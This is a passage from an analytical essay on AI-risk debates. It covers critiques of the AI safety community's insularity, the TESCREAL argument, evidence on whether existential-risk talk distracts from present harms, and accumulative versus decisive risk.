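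Some civil society groups did take part in the Bletchley summit. Mozilla and AI Now both sent representatives, and the signatories described the involvement of civil society as "selective and limited". A smaller meeting in Seoul in May 2024 was mainly for governments and AI companies, but the Paris summit of February 2025 also included civil society groups and researchers, with participants from more than 100 countries. In February 2026 India hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South, and heads of government, company executives, researchers and civil society groups attended the meeting in New Delhi. The hosts of these later meetings also broadened the agenda beyond catastrophic risks, so a critic could say that they included other people only as they talked less about extinction. Attending a large conference also gives these groups less influence than the powerful say that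 the signatories had demanded.

People can also be included in a discussion and find that others have already defined its terms. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Lazar and Nelson pointed out in *AI safety on whose terms?* that companies were investing in "AI safety" while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical research was inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit current and potential dangers.

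Wang shows how much can depend on the definition of safety. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) treated discrimination as a matter of safety, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could meet one document's standard of safety and fail the other's. If officials keep to a narrow meaning like SB 1047's when a better one is available, they may commit what Dotson calls contributory injustice. Whether the narrow meaning is adequate depends on its use, though. It may be good enough for a law on biological weapons but a bad basis for a government's whole programme on AI.

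### A close-knit field

The strongest evidence about who shapes the debate comes from research on AI safety as a community. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and examine the social, intellectual and organisational practices that keep it going.

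Ahmed and colleagues describe and analyze four places where the community works. Web forums and career advice draw people in, forecasts about AI give members common expectations, research papers turn those concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions encourage work on them. They imagine an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Her values, her career and much of her information now come from one network.

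Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed about the study. Ahmed told him that money also drew in outsiders. A fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and they regarded it as an ordinary grant without asking what project was behind it. Ahmed and some colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. She contrasted this with the disclosures expected of scientists who take tobacco money.

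Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that members of the AI safety community reinforce one another's beliefs, which is a reason to check those beliefs carefully. They show much less about exclusion. They leave out other communities, including AI ethics, so they cannot say whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. Many of the practices they describe let people in. To show exclusion, they would need to find people who had relevant knowledge to offer but could not get others to consider it. Ahmed's suggestion that some voices are crowding out others is still a conjecture.

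In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". If they did so out of dogma, AI safety researchers suffered what Fricker calls an incidental injustice. The researchers responded by building their own institutions, which move quickly but are hard to enter. Joining the Alignment Forum, a leading discussion site, requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. One philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so this criticism comes from within the field.

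People in AI safety had already criticized the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about the field's mistakes. There was no consensus, but interviewees often mentioned an overreliance on theoretical argument and insularity.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer in April 2026, went further and charged that the field had "excluded the public by design". People in the field had feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, and they had some reason to, since Bostrom's bestseller helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI. The article adds that those who feel AI's effects most are the least represented in the field, and names new graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi. It cites a survey that found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, and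 a UN report that found occupations dominated by women almost twice as likely to be highly automatable. These figures measure worry and exposure, so they don't show who works in AI safety.

Even so, this is the closest the critics have to an admission. The policy kept out nearly everyone for strategic reasons, so it does not look like identity prejudice. But epistemic oppression, in Dotson's sense, requires only persistent exclusion, not prejudice. If a field that starts out mostly male and well connected shuts out outsiders, it will exclude some groups more thoroughly than others.

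The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement on AI risk might squander the AI safety field's credibility as a body of experts and end up dropping existential risk in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres. He also doubts that most non-experts have the background to contribute productively. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and that the organised groups who turn up will decide what the law contains.

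Both arguments are about how to win. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, says his side must take "side roads to get to the destination", meaning people's worries about their children, jobs and local data centres. This would bring affected groups into the movement as allies, but it would not oblige anyone to learn from them or to change the movement's goal if, for example, a moderator in Nairobi knew something about how AI companies behave.

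### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a historical explanation for the narrowness of the debate. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that companies' ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, comes from seven overlapping ideologies. Torres spent about ten years in the movement they now criticise.

Transhumanists aim to radically enhance human beings through technology, and extropianism was their first organised movement. Singularitarians expect machines to improve themselves until they far surpass us. Modern cosmists also want to colonise and re-engineer space. The rationalist community is devoted to better reasoning and often overlaps with effective altruism. Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

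The claimed descent from eugenics runs through transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal 2025) describes the two waves of eugenics that Gebru and Torres distinguish. First-wave eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Second-wave eugenicists hoped to do so within a single generation, using genetic engineering and other new technologies. Transhumanism began among twentieth-century eugenicists and took up the newer methods. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru says she had expected a loose connection and was surprised to find a direct one in the writings of Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who helped popularise the term AGI. She and Torres also argue that the old attitudes survive, citing the community's preoccupation with IQ and some members' expressed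 approval of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence.

Their argument about accountability bears most directly on silencing. In the abstract, which appears on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, they write that the movement harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability". A company that presents AGI as a danger can call itself a safety organisation, and its exploited data workers and unsafe products then look minor beside the survival of the species.

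Some companies seem to use the word this way, a practice Transformer calls "safety-washing". But a former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides, which is hard to explain if alarm is so useful to the company. SB 1047 is also hard to explain on this theory. Fear of catastrophe led legislators to propose legal duties for developers, but OpenAI opposed the bill and the governor vetoed it.

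Gebru and Torres recommend "well-scoped" systems instead of AGI. Engineers can test a tool for diagnosing one disease because they know what it should and should not do, but nobody can write adequate tests for a machine meant to do everything. This engineering argument does not depend on any link between AGI and eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar position by examining what makes a research goal legitimate. It recommends specific goals, several approaches to them, and the inclusion of more disciplines and communities.

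Ozy Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label causes confusion because it covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI will be responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as that the future will soon become very strange and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan says that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. The paper itself is more careful and acknowledges that many people working on AGI do not hold these views.

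Brennan mainly argues that the underlying disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who do not will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from climate change at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a longtermist who saw no greater threat would take that figure seriously enough to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes.

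This is mostly right about people who expect catastrophe soon, since they don't need a theory about distant generations to care whether they and their children survive. It is less convincing when the probability of catastrophe is tiny and the argument depends on the number of future lives at stake. Calling the dispute factual also doesn't settle whose estimate to trust. Ahmed and colleagues counted forecasting among the four practices in which they saw the community reinforcing its own beliefs.

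The origin of those estimates is a poor guide to whether they are true. Galton also introduced the concept of correlation to statistics, and his politics have no bearing on whether a given correlation is real. The history of a belief helps us judge its truth only when the main evidence for it is the believer's confidence, rather than an argument or experiment that anyone can examine. If outsiders accept a forecast of doom because many clever people share it, they should care whether those people reached it independently or picked it up from one another.

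Ancestry is much better evidence about who gained influence. Torres told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders came out of this milieu, and that Yudkowsky, now among the loudest in warning of doom, helped the company get started. Torres also said that writers in the milieu almost never consider what a good future would be from Indigenous, Islamic, feminist or disabled people's points of view. That omission matters for the half of the definition of existential risk that concerns lost prospects, because someone has to decide which prospects humanity would be worse off for losing, and a small group has largely decided. It matters far less for extinction, which would be a disaster on almost anyone's view of the future.

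## Whether existential-risk talk draws attention from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. Warnings about extinction might do this by using up concern, money and legislative time that would otherwise go to those harms. If the hypothesis is true, affected groups get less than their share of public attention, which is closer to Coady's distributive injustice than to a jury's disbelief. The hypothesis is a causal claim, so evidence can count for or against it.

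### What the critics say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The following month *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It said that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were unconstructive, and that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes these main charges in *Big bang, low bar* to answer them.

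Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, complained in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Bender and Hanna (2023), in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, argue that the real threat is the harm AI tools already cause, such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software. They contrast the grand language of the extinction statement with the "toothless" promises AI companies made to President Biden two months later. *Scientific American* printed the essay in February 2024 as *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*.

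Few of these critics explain how the distraction works, but Blake Richards and three co-authors did in Noema in July 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention as well as limited money, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole public can focus on the same issue. They worried mainly about problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics. But a limit on attention does not determine which issues get less of it. A legislator who spends time on extinction might spend less on tax policy, and one alarming fact about a technology may make people more curious about its other dangers.

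### The argument premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis as an argument, drawing on editorials, blog posts and interviews. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is relevant when judging the paper, although readers can check its reasoning for themselves.

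The argument's first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that may never exist. The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI causes today.

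Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk has any of the four effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the increase and the alarm. Executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played dangers down. On framing, Google's chief executive publicly called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model unacceptable in 2024. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which a company that profited from alarm would have little reason to do. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, but signed several on deepfakes.

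They also reject the second premise, since attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they concede there could be some distraction. For example, someone worried about present harms might want developers to clean bias and abuse out of training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless.

Most of these objections offer another explanation for an effect without showing that talk of extinction contributed nothing to it. The critics also need only one of the four effects to be real. Their reconstructed argument is mostly about companies and politicians exploiting the topic, whereas the mechanism in Noema works even if everyone is sincere. The concession therefore matters more than the objections, because it changes the question to how much distraction there is.

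### Three survey experiments

The best measurements so far come from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part in only one. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

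Participants in three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be if it occurred.

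Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. But they had 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look significant by chance, so they also report P values adjusted for the number of tests. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after the adjustment.

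| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, although in Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the increase was not significant after adjustment. The headlines did not make people think AI less capable of present harms, and in Study 1 they made people think it more capable of them. In Study 3, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

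The fall of 0.42 in the last row is awkward because the distraction hypothesis predicts such a fall. Its adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05, so dismissing it would be a mistake. Study 3 did not reproduce it. The unadjusted P value there (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.3 points, which makes a true fall of 0.42 unlikely among the people in that study. But all of them were American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so Study 3 could have missed an effect confined to Britain. Participants in Study 3 also rated every statement, while those in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

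The paper's title is stronger than its experiments support. Participants read five headlines once, not years of news coverage, and the experiments do not establish how long any effect lasts. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually leaves out another, perhaps about a wrongful arrest. People can also rate a harm as serious and do nothing about it. Buolamwini complained about where money and legislative attention go, and a survey of the public cannot show how funders, legislators or editors divide their resources and attention.

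Extinction does not seem to have captured much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise people against AI's risks, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues add that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. This makes the attention of officials and funders more important, but the experiments provide the least evidence about it.

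### Laws and money since 2023

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence on laws and money comes mainly from 2023, soon after extinction became a public topic. Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation had given her organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Bender and Whittaker's Twitter followings grew in sudden jumps at about the time extinction was in the news.

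Google searches give weaker support. From January 2022 onwards, when search interest in AI existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Interest in most other topics showed no clear change. These estimates adjust for general interest in AI, but they assume that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely.

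The other signs have weaknesses too. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so grants made in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. ChatGPT also increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they would have without the debate about extinction.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. That ended the requirement that leading developers report their safety tests to the government, along with the order's measures on discrimination and workers. The efforts to reduce existential risk and to address present harms both lost ground at once, whereas one should have gained from the other's loss if they had been competing for a fixed amount of political will.

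British policy fits the critics' account better. The government created its AI Safety Institute amid alarm about extreme risks, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias, one of the critics' main concerns. However, ministers justified the change by national security and economic growth, not by the risk of extinction. The Paris summit that month also moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed this shift, arguing that resources were limited and other risks more urgent.

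Some newer laws address both kinds of risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a Connecticut act, signed in May 2026, that protects whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced models and also regulates hiring software and AI companions. The act shows that legislators can address both kinds together, although one state's example can't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

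The two causes have largely different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have paid for much of the work on present harms. Coefficient Giving's $205 million for work on advanced AI is close to what the ten foundations promised in 2023 without setting a timetable. Nobody in this debate has identified a donor that moved money from one cause to the other.

A lawsuit from November 2026 bears on *Nature*'s charge that talk of extinction weakens the case for regulation. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. In their complaint, they accuse the companies of following an "unlawful path to disaster". They cite cyberattacks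 and other harm that AI systems have already done, as well as the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity.

In this case, consumer and online-safety groups are using the industry's warnings against it, which is evidence against the idea that such warnings only help the companies. However, the court has not ruled yet, and the remedy is aimed at future systems. A freeze on new models would not help a patient whom a risk score already in use has labelled an addict.

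### The visibility gap

Critics have a reply based on governments' agendas rather than public opinion. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviews 167 papers on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. It sorts the risks and harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories, and finds that a substantial number of papers deal with bias and discrimination. Yet the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI, gave priority to speculative catastrophes. The paper calls this difference a "visibility gap".

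The review is good evidence that researchers have documented many present harms. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not analyse the two meetings' agendas in the same way, but Bletchley's agenda supports their claim. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisations behind the open letter to Sunak had made much the same complaint.

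Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming and not habitat loss. This reply doesn't work for every present harm, because some are international too. When an American company pays workers in Kenya very little to label disturbing material, neither country can easily deal with it alone. A better reply is that the lack of attention to present harms doesn't show that talk of existential risk caused it. Without the alarm about extinction, the British government might have held a summit on bias or no summit at all.

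According to Transformer, people in AI safety have long shared Leicht's worry that popular causes would crowd out existential risk. Anyone with this worry already accepts that legislative attention is limited, and cannot consistently deny this when Buolamwini makes the same point.

### How likely the risk has to be

If talk of extinction does take some attention from present harms, that may still be justified, depending on how likely extinction is. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

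Price suggests a safety standard for dangers to the whole species at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on those who want to set extinction aside. They need to be extremely confident that it won't happen, and he thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for that.

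One objection is that this principle would let anyone stop anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Critics can answer that such a survey collects guesses and doesn't measure the risk, and Ahmed and colleagues' work on forecasting in AI safety gives them some reason to ask how independent those guesses are.

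*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement, points out that industry leaders who truly believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair test of the executives' sincerity, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The essay also says that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. Price's principle is compatible with this, since it concerns which risks deserve to be taken seriously, not how much time each should get.

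The dispute over distraction therefore depends largely on how likely extinction is, the same factual disagreement that Brennan found behind the TESCREAL dispute. While that disagreement lasts, better data on searches or grants would not change many minds. Even so, people who think extinction fairly likely need not neglect present harms. Price wants the same community to work on both, and in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued for discussing present harms alongside doomsday.

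### Present harms that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the philosophers who applied epistemic injustice to generative AI, questions the division between existential risk and present harms. She uses Hinton's remark about Gebru as an example of how people usually separate them. She calls the familiar picture, in which a superintelligent machine suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity, the *decisive* hypothesis. Under her alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken the systems societies depend on, until a further shock causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

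The harms she has in mind include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. They can make one another worse. For example, if disinformation has destroyed trust in elections and the press, a government will find it harder to respond when automation throws many people out of work. None of these harms would threaten civilisation on its own, and they can compound without any machine intending it.

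Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI could raise the risk of catastrophe without approaching human intelligence. They call AI a potential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They think AI could contribute through an arms race between states, or by giving large companies and governments more power over everyone else.

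If these arguments are right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and the two causes compete less than either side supposes. But both papers describe how catastrophe could come about, not how probable it is. Kasirzadeh says the accumulated harms would have to cross a critical threshold, and leaves it to others to work out where that threshold lies. A sceptic about machine takeover could be just as sceptical about this slower route to catastrophe.

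Her argument also helps some affected groups more than others. It gives governments a new reason to act on disinformation, which could weaken a whole political system, but much less reason to act on a harm that affects few people and does not spread. Someone who cannot get painkillers because of a faulty score is entitled to a remedy whether or not the error makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.
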